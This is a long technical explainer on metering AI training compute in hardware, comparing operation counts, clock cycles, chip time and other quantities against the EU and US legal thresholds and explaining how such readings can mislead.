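# Which hardware quantities to meter for AI training compute: operations, clock cycles, energy, memory traffic and interconnect traffic compared

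## Training compute and the quantities a chip can report

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Each operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, is called a FLOP (floating-point operation). Laws in the European Union and the United States impose duties when a model's training compute passes a threshold, and proposed international agreements would cap it. Developers currently calculate the total and report it to the regulator. With compute metering, AI chips would instead record their own use in a form that outsiders could check.

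A meter on a chip could record time, clock cycles, energy, arithmetic operations, bytes moved to and from memory, or bytes sent to other chips. All of these rise during a training run, but they differ in how closely they track the number of operations and in how much the chip's operator can lower the reading.

### Training compute as a total

Training compute is an amount, like the distance on a car's odometer, not a speed. The usual abbreviations are easy to confuse because FLOPs (the amount) and FLOPS (operations per second) differ only in the case of the last letter.

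For a large language model, a rule of thumb gives the total from two numbers:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies the parameter by an input and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations. In the backward pass, when the training algorithm works out how to improve the model, the chip performs two more multiply-adds, or four operations, for each parameter. One passes the error signal to the previous layer, and the other computes the correction to the parameter. A model with a trillion parameters and 16.7 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.67×10^13, or 10^26 operations.

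For models that send each token through only part of the network, N in this estimate has to be the number of parameters active per token. The formula omits the operations that compare tokens with one another, which increase with the length of the text, and any work that the hardware repeats. Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and a reward signal then adjusts it, needs a separate calculation, because text that the model only generates takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, while text it learns from takes 6.

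Regulators adopted this number because it correlated with capability, at least for a while. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) explains that a model's loss (its error in predicting text) falls predictably as parameters, data and compute grow, along a curve that looks like a straight line on logarithmic axes. Developers acted on this pattern, and the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year for a decade, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three practical advantages of compute for regulators, drawn from the policy literature: large runs draw enough power to be detectable, governments can restrict access to the chips, and operations are countable. A developer can also estimate C before a run starts, when there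 is no model yet to test.

### The thresholds now in force

The EU AI Act sets the lowest of the main thresholds, at 10^25 operations. A general-purpose model whose training exceeded that number is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and pose systemic risk. Its provider must assess and mitigate those risks and report serious incidents. The Act allows the threshold to be changed but contains no formula for adjusting it. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26.

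California uses that higher figure as its threshold. Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026, covers general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", so developers cannot avoid the law by training in integer arithmetic. The count also includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A state department must review the definitions every year, according to the National Law Review.

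New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 definition, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. The statute as printed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) gives its effective date as 1 January 2027, although Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) described the law as taking effect in November, when the state opened the portal where developers must register. Illinois's frontier-AI law, Senate Bill 315, also begins in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states as relying on transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reports. Congress had enacted no comprehensive framework by September 2026, but Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) notes that the three state laws would accept substantially equivalent federal standards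 for some of their duties.

The 10^26 threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also set a reporting threshold for computing clusters, at a speed of 10^20 operations per second together with network links of 100 gigabits per second. A cluster running continuously at that speed would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

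Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, and that none of them has an independent technical way to check whether a figure is right or whether a developer has disclosed every relevant run.

### How far operations stand in for capability

Even an exact count of operations would be an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the company's Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates had been much higher. Kaplan attributes the recent gains more to better algorithms than to larger runs. This explanation carries some weight because Kaplan was first author of the 2020 paper that formalised the link between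 compute and performance.

The disclosure matters legally because a model that took 8×10^25 operations is not a "frontier model" in California, however capable it is, but is far above the EU's threshold. Anthropic would still be subject to California's law if any of its other models had crossed 10^26 operations, because the law applies to any developer that has trained such a model or begun to. Whether the duties that attach to each model would apply to this one is a separate question.

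*backslashN's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) calls the news a serious blow to international agreements that rely on compute verification, because if 10^26 operations are enough for a frontier model, clusters too small to monitor may soon be enough too. The post adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a later clarification on Twitter. Vladimir Nesov replied that the claim covers only "most" models, so the strongest may have used more. Using guessed inputs, Nesov also calculated that if a leading model took 3×10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it still takes 10^26. On that view, a threshold remains useful but has to fall as methods improve. Lower thresholds make metering harder, since a run of 10^25 operations needs a tenth of the chips or a tenth of the time of a 10^26 run and is therefore easier to hide.

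Kaplan's figures also bear on which operations a rule should count. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Large-scale reinforcement learning can raise capability with almost no change in that loss. It also uses operations, so a total that counted only pretraining would omit some of the work that now matters most. California's definition includes that work.

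### The parts of an accelerator

Nearly all of this arithmetic runs on accelerators, which are processors built for the matrix multiplications in neural networks. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, is typical and is the usual example in the metering literature.

The core of such a chip consists of thousands of arithmetic units, small circuits that multiply and add in parallel. A clock signal, which switches on and off more than a billion times a second, sets their pace. Each time it switches on and off is one cycle. The chip's peak rate is the number of operations all the units together can complete in a cycle, times the number of cycles per second. This rate depends on the number format, because the chip can complete more operations per second on numbers stored in fewer bits.

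The arithmetic units can only work on numbers that have reached them. Parameters and intermediate results (activations) are stored in memory chips next to the processor, in the same package, and constantly move back and forth between the two. A large model does not fit on one accelerator, so fast links such as Nvidia's NVLink carry data between accelerators in the same server, and a network carries it between servers. A slower connection, PCIe, joins the accelerator to the ordinary computer that hosts it. A power supply feeds all of this, and nearly all the electricity ends up as heat.

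A meter can measure activity in each of these parts. In January 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research institute, published a table matching the quantities a meter could measure with the kinds of work each would detect. O'Gara and colleagues adapted the table a year later. The version below adds the relevant part of the chip and uses plainer wording.

| Quantity | Part of the chip | Work it would register |
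|---|---|---|
| Uses of floating-point units | Arithmetic units | Matrix multiplication at high accuracy |
| Uses of integer units | Arithmetic units | Matrix multiplication at high speed |
| Bytes to and from memory | Memory | Parameters, activations, batches of training data |
| Bytes over the interconnect, such as NVLink | Links between chips | Training or inference spread over several chips |
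| Bytes over PCIe | Link to the host computer | Saving copies of the model, distributed training, batches of data |
| Joules (watts × time) | Power supply | How heavily the chip is in use |
| Clock cycles | Clock | How heavily the chip is in use |

No row in the table isolates training, because inference (running a finished model for its users) also consists of matrix multiplications and moves parameters out of memory in the same way. The table seems to overrate clock cycles, since a clock can keep ticking while the arithmetic units wait for data. In that case, the cycle count shows how long the chip was available rather than how much computation it did. The RAND text also mentions wall-clock time and uptime (how long a chip has been switched on) as candidates, but the table omits them.

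The H100 already has counters for most of these quantities. Ansari lists floating-point operations, instructions, NVLink and PCIe bandwidth, memory accesses and power. Nvidia built the counters for debugging, and software with access to the chip's firmware can reach them. Ansari therefore rates reusing them as the cheapest way to meter compute and the weakest against a hostile operator. A secure meter, whose value the operator cannot reset or alter, would need more than these counters.

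The choice of quantity remains unsettled. James Petrie, who worked out a detailed licensing design in 2024, argues for clock cycles if only one quantity is metered, because they are easy to track, comparatively hard to tamper with, and a fair proxy for the operations in a training run. O'Gara and colleagues, including Petrie, report that argument without adopting it. They see advantages in metering several quantities, because the readings can be checked against each other and the important input to AI development may change. They list "Which quantities should be metered" as an open research question.

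### What a meter is for

Part of the difficulty is that people want a meter for different jobs.

One use of a meter is to enforce a licence. Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a digitally signed allowance of use, which the meter reduces as the chip runs. O'Gara and colleagues describe allowances in operations or in memory transfers. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down. One case they consider is exports to countries where chips might be resold or stolen. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, likewise presents on-chip mechanisms as a remedy for weak export controls. A licence meter need not show which model the chip was training, but it has to work on each chip alone, with no auditor to correct it. An honest operator loses computing time if the meter overcounts, and a dishonest one gains some if it undercounts.

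Reporting against a legal threshold requires one total for one model, summed over thousands of chips and every stage of training, excluding all other jobs on those chips. The developer usually already has a figure from C ≈ 6ND or its own logs, which the meter would support. A 10% error matters a good deal for a run just below the threshold but hardly at all for a run at three times the threshold.

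The hardest job is verifying an agreement between parties that distrust each other, such as a limit on training between rival states. The verifier cares less about the declared run than about what the operator left out, and has to expect a well-funded attempt at deception. O'Gara and colleagues borrow a scale that runs from attackers who spend little and are very averse to discovery to attackers who spend very large sums and do not care who finds out. Ansari's survey suggests that treaty verification needs on-chip metering more than other uses do, although on-chip metering is among the least mature mechanisms the survey covers.

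### A run of 10^26 operations on H100 chips

To make the quantities comparable, this section converts one example into every unit. The example is a training run of exactly 10^26 operations on H100s in bf16, a 16-bit number format common in training. The chip's peak "dense" rate in that format is about 989 trillion operations per second. Nvidia also quotes a rate twice as high, which applies only to matrices where half the entries are zeros in a fixed pattern.

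No training run keeps a chip at its peak. The arithmetic units wait for memory and for other chips, and whole clusters stop when a part fails. Utilisation is the share of the possible operations that the job in fact performs, and the example assumes 40%:

- 989×10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 3.96×10^14 operations per second on each chip
- 10^26 ÷ 3.96×10^14 ≈ 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours

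The run takes about 117 days on 25,000 chips and 29 days on 100,000, which O'Gara and colleagues give as typical of frontier developers. The total chip-hours are the same in both cases if utilisation is the same. A run at the EU threshold of 10^25 operations would take 7 million chip-hours, or less than twelve days on 25,000 chips.

### Three tests, and two ways for a reading to mislead

Each quantity can be judged on how accurate its meter is, how well the meter resists tampering, and how well the quantity serves as a proxy for training compute. A meter is accurate if, when nobody interferes with it, a reading of a million joules means that a million joules passed through it. An accurately measured quantity may still be a poor proxy. Chip-hours, for example, can be measured almost perfectly, but converting them into operations requires an assumption about utilisation.

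If the operator of the example run improves its software and raises utilisation from 40% to 60%, the same 10^26 operations take 47 million chip-hours. A verifier who still assumes 40% will convert that reading into 6.7×10^25 operations and place the run well under the American threshold. At 20% utilisation, the run takes 140 million chip-hours, and the verifier overestimates it at 2×10^26 operations. In both cases the meter is correct and has not been tampered with. The errors come from workload dependence, the extent to which a correct reading changes with how an operator runs a job when the number of operations stays the same.

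Tampering means making the meter show something other than the true value, for instance by resetting a counter or by feeding the chip a slower clock signal than the one it reports. Discussions of metering tend to conflate tampering with workload dependence, since an operator can deliberately use either to make a large run look small, but the defences have little in common. Seals, signatures and inspections work against tampering but do nothing about the operator at 60% utilisation, who has not tampered with the meter. Against workload dependence, the verifier needs either a second measurement to determine utilisation or a bound that holds whatever the operator does. The crudest such bound is the number of operations the chips would have performed if every one had run at its peak rate throughout. For the 70 million chip-hours of the example, this is 2.5×10^26 dense bf16 operations, two and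 a half times what the run performed.

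## Counting arithmetic operations directly

A perfect operation counter would measure training compute directly, with no conversion. At the end of the example run, the counters on all 25,000 H100s would add up to 10^26 operations, or about 4×10^21 per chip. Every other quantity is used to estimate this number, so each should be judged against the direct count.

Current chips come close to recording the number of arithmetic operations they perform. But two people who agree on every event inside a chip can still disagree by a third, or by a factor of two, about how many operations a training run took, depending on how they count. Chips also don't record which model an operation was for.

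### What current chips record

An H100 has two kinds of arithmetic unit, spread over 132 identical blocks. The ordinary units work on individual numbers and handle jobs such as calculating memory addresses. The tensor cores multiply small pieces of matrices, each in a single instruction. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) reports that in one clock cycle, each block's tensor cores complete 4,096 operations in a 16-bit format, while its ordinary units complete 256 in fp32. Multiplying 4,096 by 132 blocks and the tensor cores' top speed of 1,830 million cycles per second gives the chip's peak rate of 989 trillion operations per second.

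The most direct way to count operations is to count instructions and multiply by the number of operations each one performs. *Applying the Roofline model for Deep Learning performance optimizations* (2020) uses this method on Intel processors. The widest instructions on those chips handle sixteen 32-bit numbers at once, so the researchers multiplied the count of those instructions by 16. A multiply-add performs two operations on each number, or 32 in total. The researchers' short test programs showed that the counter already accounts for this, rising by two for each multiply-add and by one for each addition.

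NVIDIA's developer tool Nsight Compute counts tensor operations on the company's accelerators. Pedersen and colleagues compared its counts with the number of operations the hardware should have executed given the matrix sizes. For the main family of matrix-multiplication programs, the two agreed to within 1,000 operations in every case. Multiplying two square matrices with 4,096 rows takes about 137 billion operations, so the discrepancy at that size is less than one part in a hundred million. These results show that the chips can support a nearly exact count. However, the tool slows the job it measures, and users have to attach it to each job separately, so it suits short tests better than a 117-day run.

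For continuous monitoring, data centres use another NVIDIA tool, the Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), which samples how busy each unit is. NVIDIA's *Profiling* documentation defines "tensor activity" as the fraction of cycles in which the tensor units were active, averaged over one second by default. A reading of 20% could mean that a fifth of the tensor units worked at full capacity for the whole second, or that all of them did so for a fifth of it. Both cases involve the same number of operations, so the ambiguity doesn't affect a total.

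The activity reading has more serious limitations. Tensor activity covers both floating-point and integer matrix instructions, and the fp32 reading also includes integer work, so neither separates floating-point from integer operations. Tensor activity is also the same for fp8 as for bf16, although the chip performs twice as many operations per cycle in fp8. On some chips, DCGM cannot read every counter at once, so it alternates between them and estimates the missing values statistically. An administrator can also pause collection, which leaves gaps in the record.

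Even the names of the readings can be misleading. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) found in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* that the utilisation of a chip's blocks sometimes exceeded that of the whole chip, which they had expected never to happen. NVIDIA's profiler also lists two tensor-activity counters that cover different instructions, as a user pointed out on NVIDIA's developer forum. A verifier who read only one could miss part of the work.

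### How far the activity reading is from a count

Pedersen and colleagues turned the activity reading into an estimate of utilisation:

utilisation ≈ tensor activity × (actual clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

If the tensor cores are active in half of all cycles and the clock runs at 80% of its maximum, the chip is working at 40% of its peak rate. Multiplying this percentage by the peak rate and the elapsed time gives the number of operations.

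The team tested this on 500 matrix multiplications of random size for each chip and number format. On the H100 in a 16-bit format, the estimate was off by 1.9 percentage points on average, and it was consistently too high because of padding. The chip processes matrices in tiles of fixed size, and when a matrix does not fill the last tile, the software adds zeros, which the chip also multiplies. For matrices with at least 4,096 rows, padding added 2–3% to the operations on average when the dimensions were multiples of 128, and about 5% when they were not. Correcting for padding reduced the average error to 0.06 percentage points.

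The remaining errors are small or avoidable. One H100's clock speed varied between about 1,200 and 1,560 MHz during one sustained job, but such swings almost cancelled out over 50 minutes of sampling on the newer GB200. Ignoring the ordinary units hardly matters, since matrix multiplications make up 99.8% of the floating-point operations in a typical transformer layer. An analyst who used the H100's general top speed of 1,980 MHz instead of its tensor cores' top speed would underestimate the total by nearly 8%.

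These errors are in percentage points of utilisation, so the relative errors in the operation count are larger. At 40% utilisation, a two-point error is 5% of the operations, or 5×10^24 operations in the example run.

The estimate was much less accurate in real training. Pedersen and colleagues compared it with the utilisation that the training software reported for 608 jobs on H100s. The averages were almost identical, at 25.0% and 25.1%, but the typical gap for a single job was 6.2 percentage points, about a quarter of the reading. The gap was under five points for all job sizes from 768 chips upwards. For the largest jobs, on 5,888 chips, it was 1.5 points, but that was still about a tenth of their utilisation, which was only about 14%.

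The largest differences between the two figures came from errors in the training software. In one job on 288 chips, the software reported 54% utilisation while the hardware counters showed 26%. The software calculated operations as if parts of the model worked on vectors of 2,048 numbers, but the model first compressed them to 512. This error roughly tripled the reported number of operations. Correcting it lowered the software's figure to 18%, well below the counter reading.

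Regulators currently rely on calculations of this kind. The researchers in this case had no reason to deceive anyone, yet a threefold error would make a run of 4×10^25 operations appear to exceed 10^26. A hardware reading would be worth having even if it only helped catch honest mistakes.

### What counts as one operation

Even if a chip counted every operation exactly, the total would depend on how the rule-makers defined an operation, and number formats cause the largest difference.

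*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the dense peak rate of the A100, the H100's predecessor, as 19.5 trillion operations per second in fp32 on its ordinary units, 312 trillion in bf16 and 624 trillion in int8, an 8-bit integer format. The H100's peak also doubles from bf16 to fp8. At 40% utilisation, the example run's 10^26 operations would take 70 million chip-hours in bf16 and 35 million in fp8.

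Kimpson and colleagues count each of these operations equally, so a multiply-add is two operations in any format. This keeps the total consistent with the 6ND formula, which has no term for precision. The alternative is to weight each operation by its number of bits. An fp8 operation would then count as half a bf16 operation, and the example training run would total 5×10^25 if it used fp8.

Counting an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit operation has some logic, since it takes about half as much chip time and gives a less precise result. But developers would gain nothing from 8-bit operations if each contributed only half as much to the finished model, so their use suggests that a weight of half is too low. Weighting would also loosen any cap, because a developer could double the size of a run by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, and double it again with 4-bit numbers. Pedersen and colleagues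 describe a training run on 6,144 chips that already mixed all three formats.

Mixed formats also make it harder to convert an activity reading into operations, because each format has its own peak rate. Pedersen and colleagues use an average weighted by operations:

effective peak = total operations ÷ (sum over formats of operations in that format ÷ peak rate of that format)

If half of the operations on an H100 are in bf16 and half in fp8, the effective peak is about 1,319 trillion operations per second. This is below the midpoint of the two formats' peak rates because the slower format takes up more of the time. Calculating the effective peak requires the number of operations in each format, which is what the verifier is trying to find out. A meter would need a separate counter for each format, or the verifier would have to trust the developer's account.

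The count also depends on how zeros are treated. Multiplying a matrix of M rows and K columns by one of K rows and N columns takes 2MNK operations. If half the entries of one matrix are zeros in the fixed pattern that the H100 supports, the chip skips them and performs only MNK operations. A counter based on matrix size would still record 2MNK, whereas a counter of actual multiplications and additions would record MNK. For a training run that used this method throughout, the first counter could record 10^26 operations and the second 5×10^25. With padding, the chip performs more operations than the training algorithm requires, because it multiplies the added zeros.

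Integer operations are easier to deal with. Matrix multiplication in int8 does the same job as in fp8, and California's law already counts it. Chips also use integers to calculate memory addresses, which a literal count would include. But even if an H100's non-tensor units worked in every cycle at their fp32 rate, they would add only about 16% to the tensor operations of a run at 40% utilisation. A rule could exclude address calculations by counting only matrix multiplications.

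### Recomputed activations

The backward pass of training needs the activations that the forward pass produced. Storing them all takes a great deal of memory, so developers often discard most of them and run the forward pass again when the backward pass needs them. This leaves the finished model unchanged, but the chips do more work:

- forward pass: 2ND
- repeated forward pass: 2ND
- backward pass: 4ND
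- total: 8ND

If developers recompute all the activations, the chips execute 8ND hardware operations, a third more than the 6ND model operations the algorithm requires. For the model with a trillion parameters (N) and 16.7 trillion tokens (D), an exact counter would show 1.33×10^26 operations instead of 10^26. At the same rate of work on each chip, the run would take 94 million chip-hours instead of 70 million. Recomputing only some of the activations puts the operation count between 6ND and 8ND.

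Pedersen and colleagues came across this when the software training an image and video model on 256 chips reported 26% utilisation but the hardware counters showed 34%. The software had left out the repeated forward pass. Including it raised the software's figure to 33%.

A dishonest operator could train on extra data and attribute the additional operations to recomputation. An exact count of 1.33×10^26 operations would be consistent with both a run of 10^26 model operations with full recomputation and a run with a third more training data and no recomputation. To distinguish them, the verifier would need evidence of which computations the chips performed.

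### What the EU and US rules count

In an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission tells developers to count all operations equally, whatever their floating-point precision, and allows them to leave out recomputed activations. The EU total is therefore closer to 6ND than to the number of operations the chips execute.

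The Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. That covers fine-tuning as well as generating synthetic training data, unless the data are publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. Developers may leave out the following:

- evaluations and other diagnostic work
- exploratory research and failed experiments from which only people learn
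- the training of a larger model whose outputs then help to train this one (distillation)
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models used in reinforcement learning

A chip's counter would register all of this work, whether or not it belongs in the training compute total. A verifier could not solve this by counting only the operations that update parameters, because generating synthetic data uses only forward passes and still belongs in the total.

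Developers may estimate the total from chip usage or from the model's architecture, and the Commission expects the estimate to be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer that reports 10^25 operations might therefore have used between 7×10^24 and 1.3×10^25. The padding and clock errors of today's counters are minor compared with that margin, but the 33% difference from full recomputation slightly exceeds it.

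California's definition, as Orrick gives it, is broader and sets the threshold at more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", the same unit Executive Order 14110 used. The phrase doesn't distinguish model operations from hardware operations. Taken literally, it arguably includes recomputation, since the chips perform those operations too. On that reading, a developer with 7.5×10^25 model operations would reach the threshold by recomputing every activation, but the EU's rules would still count 7.5×10^25.

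### Attributing operations to a model

A legal threshold applies to one model, but a chip's counter adds up every job the chip has done. According to NVIDIA's documentation, DCGM's readings do not identify which program or instruction produced a value. Even a verifier who could tell training from inference, as the classifier in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) is meant to do, would not know which training operations were for the same model.

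Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe two ways to exploit this. A developer could claim that 80% of a data centre was serving customers and 20% was training, when all of it was working on one large run. Or it could declare several unrelated runs, one after another, that were really stages of the same run. In both cases every chip's total could be correct.

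Their solution is to attach the count to the data. Each accelerator's output would carry a record of all the operations that could have influenced it, including those on other accelerators. The design relies on an "interlock", a component through which all data must pass on its way into or out of the accelerator, with a small trusted processor that reads the data inside a protective enclosure. Petrie and Aarne assume that the interlock already has a count of the local accelerator's operations, whether from performance counters, the programs sent to the chip or an estimate based on power. The method then works as follows:

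1. The operator switches each accelerator off and on again, which erases any data left in it.
2. The interlock gives itself a new session number and sets the count for that session to zero.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another, the interlock puts its whole log in front of the data. The log lists every accelerator that has contributed so far, with a separate count for each.
4. The receiving interlock adds any accelerators that are missing from its own log. For those already listed, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

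The separate counts prevent double counting. Suppose that accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each accelerator kept only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and arrive at 5,000. The first 2,000 would have counted twice. With separate entries, the logs develop like this:

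| Event | Log at A | Log at B |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A 2,000 | B 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A 2,000 | A 2,000, B 0 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | A 2,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A 2,000, B 1,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000 |

B's log lists 2,000 for A. When A receives the log, it keeps its own entry unchanged because the listed figure is no higher. The total is 3,000, which is correct. In a real run, accelerators exchange results constantly, so simple addition would soon produce totals that are far too high.

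An accelerator can keep computing during a long transmission, so the log at the front may be out of date by the time the last of the data leaves. The interlock would add an allowance to its count in advance and stop the transmission if the accelerator exceeded that allowance. Incoming data would wait until the transmission ended. Because the receiver keeps the highest count instead of adding counts together, the allowance causes a fixed error that does not build up with each exchange.

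The harder problem is data from outside the cluster. An operator could save a half-trained model, restart the accelerators with their counts at zero and load the model again as if it were ordinary training data. To prevent this, the interlock would record a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of all incoming data. An auditor would later confirm either that they had inspected data with that fingerprint and found it to be of human origin, or only that the data had existed for some months. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a cap of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay, an operator would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 by chaining runs together. For runs in parallel, a delay of a few seconds might be enough. Small amounts of unexplained data could enter freely if the log tracked the accumulated total.

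Storage requirements are low. A 16-byte session number and a 12-byte count for each source take about 30 megabytes for a million accelerators, or under one megabyte for the 25,000 in the example. When a model leaves the cluster, it would carry a signed certificate with the detailed log, so a verifier could later combine it with other results without counting any source twice.

However, the log's total differs from the EU's measure because it includes every operation that could have influenced the result, including all recomputation and any evaluation an accelerator performed before it next sent data. Overcounting is safe when enforcing a cap, but a developer close to the threshold would want to subtract this work and would need other evidence to do so. Petrie and Aarne also mention that the log might miss work on messages an accelerator never sends, such as failed attempts at synthetic reasoning.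 The Commission wants such discarded samples included. Because the local count is cumulative, these operations should appear in the log the next time the accelerator sends anything, and would be lost only if it never did.

Most importantly, the logs are accurate only if the local counts are. If an operator can make one accelerator report only half of its operations, the log will carry the false count through the whole cluster uncorrected.

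### The lack of a working prototype

Nobody had shown a working counter of this kind by April 2026. Ansari classified on-chip metering as "requires R&D", citing an earlier assessment by Barnett and colleagues that found no functional prototypes. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) started from the lack of trustworthy usage monitoring on commercial chips and tested ways to measure activity without trusted hardware.

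This seems to have still been the case in November, when Kimpson and colleagues wrote that the secure read-out paths and verified monitoring firmware "do not yet exist". They cite Ansari for this, so it is weak independent confirmation, but they had good reason to mention any newer device.

The closest thing to a prototype operation counter measures power instead. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) reported that a proof of concept was under way, built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit and not intended to meet all of the paper's security requirements. By 2025, according to Petrie and Aarne, an existing prototype was using high-resolution power measurements, so it would have to estimate operations from energy.

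Much of the system is already running, but without the security. Pedersen and colleagues have deployed their activity-based estimate across large fleets of accelerators, and NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* describes a service that collects DCGM readings from enrolled machines. Both depend on software running on the operator's own computers. That may be good enough for a regulator dealing with cooperative companies, and Ansari would use the existing counters in that case.

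Petrie and Aarne wanted secure hardware ready by 2027, in time for the large data centres now under construction. They favoured modifying network components because this would be quicker than redesigning the accelerators. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that widespread deployment would take another four years. If work began at the end of 2026, on-chip counters would therefore come into wide use between 2032 and 2034.

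## Wall-clock time and clock cycles

Cloud companies charge by the chip-hour, so they already record which chips each customer uses and for how long (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud*). Clock cycles are almost as easy to record. Neither quantity measures how much arithmetic the chip did, so most of the error comes from converting them into operations.

### What counts as chip time

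Chip time has several meanings that differ noticeably in practice. For example, the AI company Reflection pretrained its Beam language model on 6,144 NVIDIA GB300 accelerators, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

- Wall-clock time is the time from the start of a job to its end. For Beam's pretraining this was 21.9 days, or 3.2 million chip-hours over all the chips.
- Powered-on time (uptime) runs whenever a chip is switched on, whatever it is doing. Reflection's racks hold 72 accelerators each, but the company assigns only 64 to the main job. The other eight are spares that run less important work. Uptime for those racks would cover 6,912 chips, an eighth more than the run used.
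- Busy time includes only periods when the chip is executing a program. Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of the 21.9 days, and the training job had to recover from interruptions 103 times. Steps that survived into the final model took up 77% of the wall-clock time, or about 17 days.
- The number of clock cycles depends both on how long the clock runs and on how fast.

A busy chip may be doing very little arithmetic. Pedersen and colleagues describe a training job for a robotics model on 256 H100s in which someone had left a debugging option on. Before each exchange of data, the software ran extra checks through the host computers' CPUs, and the tensor cores were idle for most of every training step. Utilisation rose 2.5-fold when the team removed the option. The chips had been busy throughout, so a busy-time meter would have recorded about 2.5 times as many hours for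 the same training before the fix as after it.

### From time and cycles to operations

Converting chip time into operations takes four numbers:

operations = chips × seconds × peak rate × utilisation

With cycles, added up over all the chips, a verifier can calculate a ceiling without knowing the utilisation:

operations ≤ cycles × operations per cycle

All the blocks of an H100 together complete up to 540,672 bf16 operations per cycle. The example run took 70 million chip-hours, or 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds. If the clocks ran at the tensor cores' top speed of 1.83 GHz throughout:

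- 2.5×10^11 seconds × 1.83×10^9 cycles per second ≈ 4.6×10^20 cycles
- 4.6×10^20 cycles × 540,672 operations per cycle ≈ 2.5×10^26 operations

This is the same ceiling as the one calculated from chip-hours at the peak rate. The run's 10^26 operations fall short of it only because 60% of the arithmetic units' capacity went unused.

The clock rarely stays at its top speed because the chip slows it down to stay within power and heat limits. This also changes how much energy each operation takes. In a test by Pedersen and colleagues, an H100 continuously multiplying large matrices averaged 1,352 MHz, 26% below the maximum. If every chip in the example ran at that speed and still used 40% of its capacity in each cycle, the run would take 95 million chip-hours instead of 70 million. A verifier who multiplied those hours by the advertised peak rate and 40% would get 1.35×10^26 operations, and the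 ceiling based on time would rise to 3.4×10^26. The cycle count would still be 4.6×10^20 and its ceiling 2.5×10^26, because a slower clock spreads the same cycles over more hours.

The clock speed cancels for a simple reason. The peak rate is the number of operations per cycle times the top clock speed, and utilisation includes the ratio of actual speed to top speed. When the two are multiplied, the top speed drops out. Seconds times actual speed is just the number of cycles, which leaves:

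operations = cycles × operations per cycle × share of capacity used in each cycle

Counting cycles therefore removes the smaller of the two unknowns in the time-based estimate, but the share of capacity used is still unknown.

The ceiling is reliable only if the verifier makes the right assumptions about the chip. A counter attached to the H100's general clock, which can run faster than the tensor cores' clock, could read 8% too high. The ceiling would still be valid with that error, but the number format is a bigger problem. A verifier who can't rule out fp8 has to double the example's ceiling to 5×10^26 operations, five times what the run performed.

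### Utilisation in recent training runs

The 40% in the example looks high. Pedersen and colleagues put the healthy range for training at 35–50%, but the average across a group of NVIDIA's own large clusters was about 20% over two weeks, though only about a fifth of the workloads there reported a figure. In their sample of 608 jobs, the average was 35% for jobs on 1,024 chips and 12% for jobs on 1,536, so job size alone is a poor predictor.

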